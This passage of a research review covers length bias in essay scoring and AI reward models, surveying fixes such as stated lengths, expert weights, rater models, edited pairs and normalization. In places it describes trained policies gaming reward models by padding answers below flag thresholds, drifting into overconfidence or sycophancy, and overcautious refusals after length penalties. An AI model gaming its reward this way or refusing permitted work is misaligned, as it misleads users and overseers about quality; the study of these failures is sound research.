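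### Stating the length

If a task doesn't specify a length, writers have to guess how much to write, and raters have to decide whether length matters. In Perelman's comparison, length explained far less of the variance in scores when students had plenty of time and a word limit. A stated length also changes the construct, because a 900-word answer to a task that asks for 300 words has failed to follow an instruction. A rater can mark it down without judging the quality of the extra 600 words.

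In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to reward models. They object to methods that force quality and length to be unrelated, because some prompts ask for a particular length. Instead, they train the reward model to check whether a response's length matches what the prompt asks for.

They first tested how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. They trained six models on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation. The models still matched people's choices 56–65% of the time, about as often as with the correct prompt, and chose the same response as before in more than 85% of cases. People had preferred the longer response in 60% of the test pairs, so length could explain much of this.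 But a fluent and well-informed response can also look better to someone who hasn't seen the question.

The obvious remedy is to add length instructions to the prompts and train on ordinary pairs of responses. Cai and colleagues found that reward models trained this way soon learned to check length but became worse at judging quality. Their own method keeps the response the same and changes the prompt:

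- For a response that people preferred, they add a length limit that the response breaks. The model should give the response a higher reward without the limit.
- For a response that people rejected, they add a limit that the response meets. The model should give the response a higher reward with the limit.

For example, a preferred answer of 200 words should earn less if the prompt asks for 150 words or fewer, and a rejected answer of 120 words should earn more. The loss for these comparisons is

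−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w) ) − λ log σ( r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l) ),

where x₁ is the prompt with a limit that the preferred response y_w breaks, x₂ is the prompt with a limit that the rejected response y_l meets, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The researchers add these comparisons to the original training data. Using only the first kind created a new bias: the models gave lower rewards whenever a prompt stated a limit, even if the response met it.

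The test set contained two GPT-4o rewrites of each pair of responses, one in which the preferred response was longer and one in which it was shorter. A judge that chose only by word count would therefore score 50%.

| Reward model | Ordinary training | ODIN | Stated lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

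These gains are large, but it isn't obvious why the method works. If a reward is the sum of quality and a length bonus, q(x, y) + b(|y|), the bonus cancels in each new comparison because both sides have the same response, so the comparison doesn't directly change the bonus. The original pairs, which taught the model the bonus, are still in the training data. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model that explicitly understands length relies on it less, even without an instruction to do so. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

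The benefits extended to trained policies. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy trained with DPO won 64.3% of its comparisons with the model it started from. A policy trained with Park and colleagues' length-regularized DPO won 42.6%, with answers of about the same length. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and the researchers tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

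### Letting experts set the weights

A scoring guide, or rubric, lists the qualities that raters should reward. If it has separate traits, such as organization and grammar, each needs a weight in the overall score. Weights fitted to human scores by regression reproduce whatever credit the raters give for length. Experts can instead choose weights that reflect their idea of good writing.

Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, compared the two approaches using e-rater and essays for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. Each of 1,255 eighth-grade students wrote an informative essay and a persuasive one on a computer. Two committees of five writing experts weighted e-rater's five groups of features. They chose their first weights knowing only what each group was supposed to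 measure, and revised them after learning how e-rater measured it. Only committee 1 saw e-rater's usual weights before choosing its final ones.

The table shows the weights for the informative essay, in percent.

| Feature group | Committee 1, first | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, first | Committee 2, final | E-rater's usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13 | 25 | 16 | 23 | 43 |
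| Organization and development | 37 | 24 | 36 | 29 | 14 |
| Topical vocabulary | 28 | 19 | 35 | 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 30 |

The committees' first weights were much closer to each other than to e-rater's. After seeing e-rater's weights, committee 1 moved its own closer to them, raising the weight for length from 11% to 19%. Members of the same committee also disagreed, which the averages don't show. In committee 1, members' weights for length on this essay ranged from 10% to 40%.

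ETS set the 30% weight for length in the last column as a default, because it didn't want length to have too much influence, and used regression only to divide up the other 70%. The difference between 30% and 2% therefore comes from two groups of people disagreeing about how much length should count.

Ben-Simon and Bennett then scored 1,005 students' essays with each set of weights. They compared these scores with human ratings, word counts and, for 687 of the students, results on other NAEP essays. The table gives the correlations for the informative essay.

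| Scorer | With a human rating | With word count | With writing on other essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | – | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Older e-rater, features chosen by regression | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| E-rater's usual weights | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Committee 1's weights | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Committee 2's weights | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Committee 1 gave length less weight than e-rater usually does, yet its scores followed length more closely. Ben-Simon and Bennett attribute this to the extra weight the committee gave to organization and development, whose two features largely duplicate the word count. This explanation fits the persuasive essay, where length, organization and development together had 48% of the weight under committee 1 and 39% under e-rater's usual weights. It fits the informative essay less well, because the totals were almost the same, at 43% and 44%.

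Committee 2 gave length almost no weight, but its scores still correlated with word count more strongly than the human ratings did. This is a common result for scoring programs. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite one study in which length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater's scores and another in which it accounted for 85% of the variance in IntelliMetric's.

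The expert weights also reduced agreement with the human raters. Compared with e-rater's usual weights, exact agreement fell by 3 to 7 percentage points with committee 1's weights and by 6 to 14 points with committee 2's. Two checks suggest that the raters were not wrong and that the lower agreement is therefore a drawback. Committee 2's scores were no better at predicting how students wrote on other essays. And when the experts reviewed essays that their own weights had scored very differently from a human rater, they mostly sided with the rater.

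For that review, Ben-Simon and Bennett chose 60 essays per committee and topic, all with a gap of two to four points between the two scores. The experts saw both scores without knowing which was which, and could choose one or give a different one. In three of the four samples, their judgments correlated at 0.80 to 0.86 with the human scores but at only 0.28 to 0.52 with the scores from their own weights. They mainly cited content and organization as their reasons. Some of the essays that e-rater had overrated did little more than restate the question.

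The experts' weights failed because e-rater's features did not measure what the experts had in mind. Its measure of organization, for example, was based on the parts of a five-paragraph essay, which the experts considered too narrow. Some experts gave weight to features they disliked only to avoid giving it to features they disliked more. Messick calls this kind of gap in what a test measures construct underrepresentation, and changing the weights cannot correct it. Ben-Simon and Bennett recommend starting with the statistical weights and letting experts adjust them modestly. This is sensible for a program that counts features, but experts may be able to depart further from the statistical weights with an AI judge that can assess content.

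#### Attribute ratings and checklists

Preference learning has two close counterparts to scoring traits separately. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer who trains a reward model to predict all five ratings can then choose how much weight to give each one, including zero or negative weight for verbosity. But if annotators also rate longer responses as more helpful, length will still affect the total, as it did with committee 2's weights.

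The other counterpart is a rubric reward, in which an AI judge checks a response against a list of yes-or-no items. The reward is

Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, used such a reward to train a 9-billion-parameter language model that comments on school essays and scores them. Their checklist for the comments has 166 items, which cover what a comment should mention, whether it cites evidence from the essay, whether its claims are accurate and whether it is safe. The trained model's scores reached a QWK of 0.803 on the ASAP essays, and in paired comparisons people favored its comments over those of a version trained only to score accurately.

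Walsh and Ivan's results suggest that a judge that checks specific items may be less sensitive to length than one that gives an overall impression. But a checklist can also encourage longer responses. All 166 items have equal weight, so a sentence that satisfies one more item adds 1/166 to the reward, whether or not the student needs to hear it. Equal weights also make the importance of each quality depend on how many items address it. If half the items concerned coverage, coverage would count for half the reward, even if no expert had chosen that weight.

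### Training raters and estimating their severity

Testing programs train their raters on sample essays with agreed scores, test them before they start and monitor them while they work. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers scoring a language test were as consistent as raters on operational tests even before seeing the scoring guide. Training increased their agreement with one another and with the reference scores, while further experience had little effect.

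Long essays need particular attention in monitoring. *Features of difficult-to-score essays* (Wolfe, Song and Jiao, 2016) found that essay length and vocabulary variety explained 25% of the variance in how easily raters could match expert scores.

If the experts who set the reference scores give credit for length, however, training teaches new raters to do the same. The two earlier comparisons that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite are at least consistent with this, since experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did. But there is a more innocent explanation. Random error weakens a score's correlation with everything, including length. Suppose that two groups give length the same credit, and that their scores would correlate with it at 0.60 if they made no random errors. If the novices' reliability is 0.70 and the experienced raters' is 0.80, the observed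 correlations will be

0.60 × √0.70 = 0.50 and 0.60 × √0.80 = 0.54.

The experienced raters' scores follow response length more closely only because these raters are more consistent. Experience doesn't seem to stop raters from scoring by length, but these comparisons can't show that it causes them to do so.

Training never makes raters equally strict, so many programs estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. For two adjacent scores, k − 1 and k, it assumes that

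log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − task difficulty − rater severity − step k,

where "step k" is how hard it is to move from the lower score to the higher one. Take an essay with a quality of 1.5, a task difficulty of 0.5 and a step of 0.6 between scores of 3 and 4. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.4, so if the essay receives a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 60%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right side is −0.6 and the chance is 35%. If enough raters score some of the same essays, the model can estimate the severity of each one and stop an essay's result from depending on who happened to read it.

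*A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* (Zhai, Haudek and colleagues, 2021) used the model to compare several sources of irrelevant variance in a video-based test for science teachers. On a task about analyzing students' thinking, the choice of classroom scenario mattered substantially, but rater severity and raters' sensitivity to the scenario did not. On a task about responding to students, all three mattered.

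The model can't remove a habit that all the raters share. Suppose that every rater adds 0.5 for each standard deviation of length. The right side becomes

(quality + 0.5 × length) − task difficulty − rater severity − step k.

Quality and the length bonus always appear together, so the model can't separate them. It will estimate the quality of an essay two standard deviations longer than average as 2.5 instead of 1.5, and it will predict every rating as well as it would if the essay's quality were 2.5.

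If raters differ in how they respond to length, the model can detect the difference. Testing specialists call this differential rater functioning. According to *Rater effects*, it occurs when a rater is harsher or more lenient depending on an identifiable aspect of the assessment. If one rater adds 0.5 per standard deviation of length and another adds 0.1, the data show a difference of 0.4. The difference would be the same if the first rater added 0.2 and the second subtracted 0.2, so the model can't identify which rater is right.

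The same limit applies to preference data. Severity cancels out when an annotator chooses between two responses, but a developer can still estimate annotator j's taste for length:

P(j prefers A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + (γ + uⱼ) · (length of A − length of B) ).

Here γ is the taste that all annotators share and uⱼ is how far annotator j departs from it. The data can reveal uⱼ, but if nothing prevents the reward r from depending on length, γ can become part of r.

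### Screening responses and accepting a scorer

Testing programs also look for responses that an automated scorer is likely to misjudge. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) use the term CIRS for attempts to raise a score by means unrelated to the construct. The essays that restated the question in Ben-Simon and Bennett's study are easy to detect because they share so many words with the prompt. A testing program can flag such an essay and send it to a human rater instead of trying to correct the score.

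Flags only catch extreme cases. A 400-word essay that needed only 300 words isn't flagged, so its score stands. A policy in training could also learn to pad its responses to just below the length that triggers a flag. When a judge compares responses, a developer could ask people to review cases where it chose a much longer response or where removing the padding reverses its verdict. The judge's confidence is a weaker guide to which cases need review, as the tests of JEV showed.

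Before a program starts scoring real tests, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Williamson, Xi and Breyer set out widely used rules for this at ETS in 2012. An automated scorer should

- reach a QWK of at least 0.70 with human scores
- agree with people at most 0.10 less than two people agree with each other
- give an average score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for each subgroup of test-takers.

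These rules would do little to exclude a scorer that counts words. Rangel and Davalos's calibrated word counter misses the first rule by only 0.012 and easily meets the second, because it came within 0.06 of the agreement between human raters. Their formula that adds the word count to three AI models meets both rules.

The subgroup rule can detect a length bias that doesn't show in the overall average. Suppose a scorer gives 0.3 standard deviations more credit than human raters for each standard deviation of length. Its overall average can still match the human average, because the extra credit for long essays offsets the lost credit for short ones. But if one group of students writes essays half a standard deviation longer than average, its scores will be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations too high, which breaks the rule. The rule misses the bias if the groups write equally long essays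 or if the human raters share the bias.

Williamson and colleagues also proposed a check that doesn't rely on agreement. Barkaoui and Woodworth report that Williamson's group expected human and automated scores that measure similar constructs to relate to other measures in similar ways. Ben-Simon and Bennett's results show why this check is useful. The older e-rater agreed with human ratings of the informative essay almost as well as the newer one did, but its scores were less closely related to the students' other writing than human scores were. Developers of AI judges could make a similar comparison using an outcome that doesn't depend on preferences, such as whether users' code ran.

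### Training on edited pairs

Fleckenstein and colleagues gave trainee teachers essays in which quality and length varied independently. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) build the same kind of crossed design into a reward model's training data in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They sampled 50,000 comparisons from a large public dataset, all with the longer response preferred, and had GPT-4o-mini write enough variants for about 945,000 comparisons. Half keep the content and change the length, by adding or removing filler and repetition. The other half keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

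They then looked for comparisons in which length had determined the outcome. They had an existing reward model choose between the two original responses, A and B, and choose again after they replaced one of them with a longer or shorter variant with the same content. They classified a pair as biased if more than half of these replacements reversed the choice, which was true of 47% of the pairs.

Suppose that the model chose A in a biased pair because A was longer. The new training data then includes two kinds of comparison:

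| Comparison | Length | Content | Labeled winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ (A cut to the length of B) and B | Same | Different | B |
| A and A″ (A with worse content) | Same | Worse in A″ | A |

Nobody checked that B is better than A′. The label comes from the reward model's reversal, on the assumption that its choices reflect content once the lengths match. If cutting A removed something useful, or if the model is bad at judging content, the label is wrong. A classifier checked whether the edits preserved the meaning, but it accepted more than 99% of them, which is surprisingly high given that Chen and colleagues' human annotators often disagreed about whether padding had changed a claim.

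To measure the remaining bias, Kim and colleagues used Arena votes in which people had chosen a much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with 24.9% of these votes, and the fully retrained one agreed with 49.3%. The retrained model no longer favored the longer response, but its agreement with the votes was only about chance level. On RewardBench, its average accuracy was 0.49 before retraining and 0.51 afterwards. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance, but accuracy was already near chance before retraining, so it had little room to fall.

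The policies provide better evidence. A policy trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of its comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat. With the retrained reward model, the policy won 32.6%, although its answers were only a little over half as long. The policy trained with ODIN gave answers about as short but won only 11.3%.

The design may also explain why agreement with the Arena votes stayed at 24.8% when the researchers used LoRA, a method that changes only a small part of the model. They attribute this failure to the limits of partial fine-tuning. Both kinds of comparison match the responses for length, so any fixed length bonus cancels, as it does in Cai and colleagues' method. Training on such pairs keeps a new model from learning a bonus but does little to remove an existing one. Tie training avoids this problem because its pairs differ in length, so any bonus increases the loss.

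### Swapping responses between prompts

Edited pairs require the developer to know which feature to edit. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid this by reusing responses that the dataset already contains. They distinguish between qualities that depend on the prompt, such as answering the question, and artifacts that don't, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. To each prompt they add responses written for two other prompts, and label the new comparisons by rule:

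- If only one response was written for the prompt, it wins.
- If neither was, the comparison is a tie.

Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset are mostly longer than the rejected ones. Under the first rule, a response written for the prompt beats one that wasn't, regardless of length. Under the second, a long preferred response and a short rejected one from another conversation count as a tie, so the longer one isn't favored. The same applies to any other artifact, including those nobody has noticed.

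Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons, in about 60% of which the preferred response was longer. The method can produce 14 new comparisons for each original one, but most are too easy to teach the model anything. They therefore examined a random half and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million. If the longer response won half of the 1.7 million new comparisons, its share overall would fall from 60% to

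(0.7 × 60% + 1.7 × 50%) / 2.4 = 53%.

Keeping the comparisons that the first model got wrong should lower this further, since a model that favors length makes more mistakes when the shorter response should win.

The retrained model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, improved on most of the difficult parts of RewardBench but became less accurate on reasoning.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training | With swapped responses |
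|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, so there was less to gain. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of four points. Perhaps the new comparisons teach the model to check whether a response is on topic, which doesn't help when two solutions address the same problem and one contains a mistake. The length cue in RewardBench may also have inflated the gains elsewhere.

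The policies also improved after DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5% and the ordinary win rate from 41.1% to 43.3%, while answers became 29% shorter. ODIN's policy wrote even shorter answers, but its ordinary win rate was only 37.1%. However, leaving out the ties barely changed the AlpacaEval results: the length-controlled win rate was 51.7% and the ordinary one 43.2%. The ties are the part of the method that most directly removes credit for artifacts, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to recognize relevant answers.

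In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. An ordinary reward model then tended to select responses that began with this phrase, and the model trained with swapped responses did so less often. This is a fair test because the stock phrase is never useful. Length, however, is only partly an artifact by their definition, because the right amount of detail depends on the prompt.

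### Choosing between these remedies and normalization

Messick gives a reason to be cautious about adjusting scores after the fact. He was writing about testing programs that adjust the scores of minority groups, or compare people only with others in their own group, to achieve a social aim. He argued that these adjustments "distort the meaning of the construct as originally assessed" and that psychologists should not confuse them with valid measurement.

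The argument applies to length only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. A residual measures only how much better a response is than its length would predict. Suppose that a 600-word answer describes six treatment options, a 200-word answer describes two, and both are typical for their length. Both residuals are zero, but a patient who needs to know all six options would not consider the answers equally good. The analogy does not hold if length is entirely irrelevant, because subtracting an undeserved length bonus then removes something irrelevant from the score, whereas Messick's examples add it. Either way, anyone who publishes a corrected score should label it as corrected and also give the original, as Arena does with its rankings.

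Normalization also has advantages. It takes almost no work, while Kim and colleagues had to generate hundreds of thousands of texts. It is transparent, since anyone can inspect a published coefficient and argue that it is too large, whereas retraining spreads the change over billions of parameters. It also works on existing labels, such as past Arena votes, for which it is too late to give the raters a length limit.

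The approaches also work well together. A developer can use a few hundred counterfactual pairs that people have checked to estimate how large a length correction should be, which costs far less than building a new training set. The developer can then reuse those pairs to test later versions of the judge.

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | Cost | If length is partly relevant | How it can fail |
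|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a length | A suitable length for each prompt | Low for a new test; about twice as many training pairs for a reward model | Makes a suitable length part of the construct | The stated length doesn't suit the user |
| Expert weights and checklists | Which qualities matter and how to measure them | Experts' time and many calls to a judge | Rewards the content that takes up the space | Other features or items still reward length |
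| Rater training and severity models | Reference scores that treat length correctly | Several ratings of the same responses | Keeps the credit that raters give for length | All the raters share the bias |
| Screening | What a suspicious response looks like | Human time for each flag | Leaves ordinary scores alone | Moderate padding passes |
| Edited pairs | How to change length without changing content | Many generated responses, and people to check them | Keeps credit for content if the edits are clean | The edits change the content, or the labels are wrong |
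| Swapped responses | Which prompt each response was written for | About 3.4 times as many training pairs in *RRM* | Can remove credit for detail that is useful on most prompts | The model learns relevance instead of correctness |
| Normalization | How much of the credit for length is undeserved | Very low | Removes deserved credit if the estimate is too high | The judge starts to favor responses that are too short |

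## Checking whether a correction removed the bias or moved it

A correction can pass every test on existing responses and still make the trained policy worse. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench. But during training the policy writes new responses and shifts toward those that score highest. If longer responses no longer raise its score, it may start to sound more certain instead, and tests that cover only length will miss the change. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and four colleagues, names this outcome and discusses what evidence would distinguish it from a real improvement.

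### The possible outcomes

The classification compares two policies trained from the same reference model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. It depends on how their responses differ in true quality and in the average level of every irrelevant feature except the corrected one.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
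| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

"No effect" is a slightly misleading name because it would include a correction that made responses shorter without changing their quality. Shorter responses could save money for anyone who pays by the token.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve quality. It may instead have removed part of what makes a response good, such as useful detail, in which case no weaker version would help. Developers can tell which by applying a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the correction and measuring quality each time.

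The outcome may also depend on the data used to fit the correction. In one simulation, the reward model's score fell with length among very short responses and rose with length among longer ones. A correction fitted to responses of average length subtracted a bonus for length and led to harmful substitution. The same method added a bonus for length when it was fitted to short responses, and led to success with a side effect.

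The classification uses only averages. If a correction made a policy overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history, its average confidence would not change, and the classification would not detect the shift.

### Why scores on fixed data cannot settle the matter

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated on fixed data can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. The proof is an example with three features.

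Suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and an accuracy, all standardized. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds all three with equal weight. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. In the test data, the three features are uncorrelated.

As described earlier, rewarding a feature with weight w raises its average by w / β standard deviations in the best policy. If features are correlated in the reference model's responses, rewarding one also raises or lowers the others:

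change in feature j = (1/β) · Σ wₖ · ρⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over all the features and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between features j and k. Taking away the reward for length therefore changes average accuracy by −ρ(length, accuracy) / β, and average confidence by −ρ(length, confidence) / β. The table shows four reference models with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
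|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the published proof, confidence falls in the second and third cases. The classification counts a shift in either direction, but a rise is the more familiar problem.)

The reward model, the correction and the test data are the same in all four rows, so every benchmark score is the same. Average length falls by one standard deviation in each row. The rows differ in how length correlates with other features in the reference model's responses. If a model's longer answers are also its more accurate ones, rewarding length was incidentally improving accuracy, and the correction removes that benefit.

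Scores on fixed data can still be useful. The proof shows only that they can't always separate the outcomes, and it relies on test data that differ from what the reference model writes. If the test responses come from the reference model and β is known, a developer can weight each one by exp(r / β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training pushes the policy toward responses that the reference model rarely writes, which is when the check matters most.

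Rankings also don't show whether a correction changed the scale of the rewards. If it halves every reward, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy is unchanged. But the best policy depends on r / β, so halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy stays closer to the reference model. A change in quality could then come from weaker optimization rather than length.

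Measuring quality and the other features in both trained policies does separate the outcomes, almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, this requires a good measure of true quality and a complete list of irrelevant features, and developers rarely have either.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The researchers then tried to produce substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt (here four) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from the reward.

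They used penalties (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and trained every policy for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. To measure accuracy and confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
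|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

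Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. With the penalty at 8, the policy was right 15 percentage points less often than without a penalty, yet it was slightly more confident. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and length would have considered the correction a success. The policies trained without a penalty were about as accurate and as confident as the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the worse calibration. Sycophancy, in the last row, showed no clear trend.

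The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and that reward models already tend to prefer confident answers. Fein and colleagues' finding that hedging a correct answer lowers its reward fits this explanation. But the experiment doesn't test it directly, because the researchers didn't check whether the reward model rewarded stated confidence. They suggest a regression that would. They also measured confidence on trivia questions that asked for a probability, not on the kind of prompts used in training.

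The label "substitution" rests on a small rise in stated confidence, from 0.80 without a penalty to 0.84 with the strongest penalty. Accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. If the rise in confidence were a by-product of something else, the result would look more like overcorrection.

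The size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and a penalty of 4 was enough to reverse that. At a penalty of 4, no harmful change was clearly distinguishable from chance. Clear harm appeared at 8, which made answers shorter than the original model's. A developer who wanted only to undo the effect of training on length would have had no reason to set the penalty that high.

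The random seed must also have mattered, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty was 0.29 to 0.52, much wider than 1,000 questions alone would produce. The experiment used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It shows that a length penalty can damage accuracy in a way that common checks miss, but not how often this happens or which features the optimization pressure usually shifts to.

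Other evidence suggests that the bias doesn't always move to the same place. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Miao and colleagues tested a similar length penalty on other models in 2025 and found overcautious refusals, which are nearly the opposite of overconfidence. The bias might also move to sycophancy. The paper analyzes 14,375 answers from eight language models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although no such effect appeared in the training runs.

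### Two published corrections, tested again

The same study re-tested two corrections described earlier: Huang and colleagues' local regression on length, and Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction for verbosity. Three of the study's five researchers had also worked on Fein and colleagues' method. The researchers took prompts from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 64 responses to each prompt. For each of five reward models, they then selected the response with the highest corrected reward.

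Local regression worked very well by the usual measure. It reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length, computed across all AlpacaEval responses together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best of 64 responses to one prompt depends on the correlation within that prompt.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after local regression | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after local regression |
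|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The correction made the four newer reward models score shorter responses higher on AlpacaEval and longer ones higher on maths problems. Only DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias, ended with a bias closer to zero on both.

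The effect on quality was modest. The corrected reward models' choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected models' choices. Two reward models did significantly worse and two significantly better. The largest loss was in maths, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. Removing the verbosity direction worked better. It moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models on AlpacaEval, and the corrected choices won more than half the comparisons for four models but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

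This re-test shows a narrower problem than the proof does. A better audit would have caught the failure before any policy was trained, because anyone could calculate a within-prompt correlation on fixed data. The researchers measured no feature except length, so they can't say whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution. They also used one untuned setting for local regression, although its developers expect users to adjust the strength for each reward model.

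### What thirty published studies measured

The researchers also surveyed 30 studies of methods for reducing bias in preference learning, including most of those covered in the last two sections. None of the studies reported enough to show that its method had worked.

In five studies, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence came from the re-test above. One of the five was Park and colleagues' study of length-regularized DPO. On Reddit summaries, with β at 0.05, the method had a win rate of about 45%, compared with 56% for ordinary DPO. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but by the survey's estimate it was. Another twelve studies reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy's quality.

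No study measured how confident the trained policy's responses had become. This gap matters because a correction for length could easily shift the bias to confidence. But the lack of proof that the corrections worked does not show that they failed. Success is hard to prove because a study must show that quality rose and that no other irrelevant feature shifted, and nobody can list all such features.

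The researchers treat a shift as zero if it falls within the margin of error. This makes them more likely to report "no shift" from a smaller study, because its margin is wider. Developers should instead decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, then collect enough data to detect it.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Scores on fixed data may still help a developer choose a reward model, even if they can't settle whether a correction worked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well its benchmark predicts results in two uses. In one, each of 113 reward models chose responses from 16 candidates on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they chose was 0.87.

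Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality.

Compatibility with the policy mattered more than benchmark score. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse a high-scoring reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself. The finding agrees with the proof's central point, that the same reward model can affect different reference models differently, but it doesn't show that surface features caused the drop.

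The choice of statistic also matters. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Arena users compared the versions in 12,190 votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

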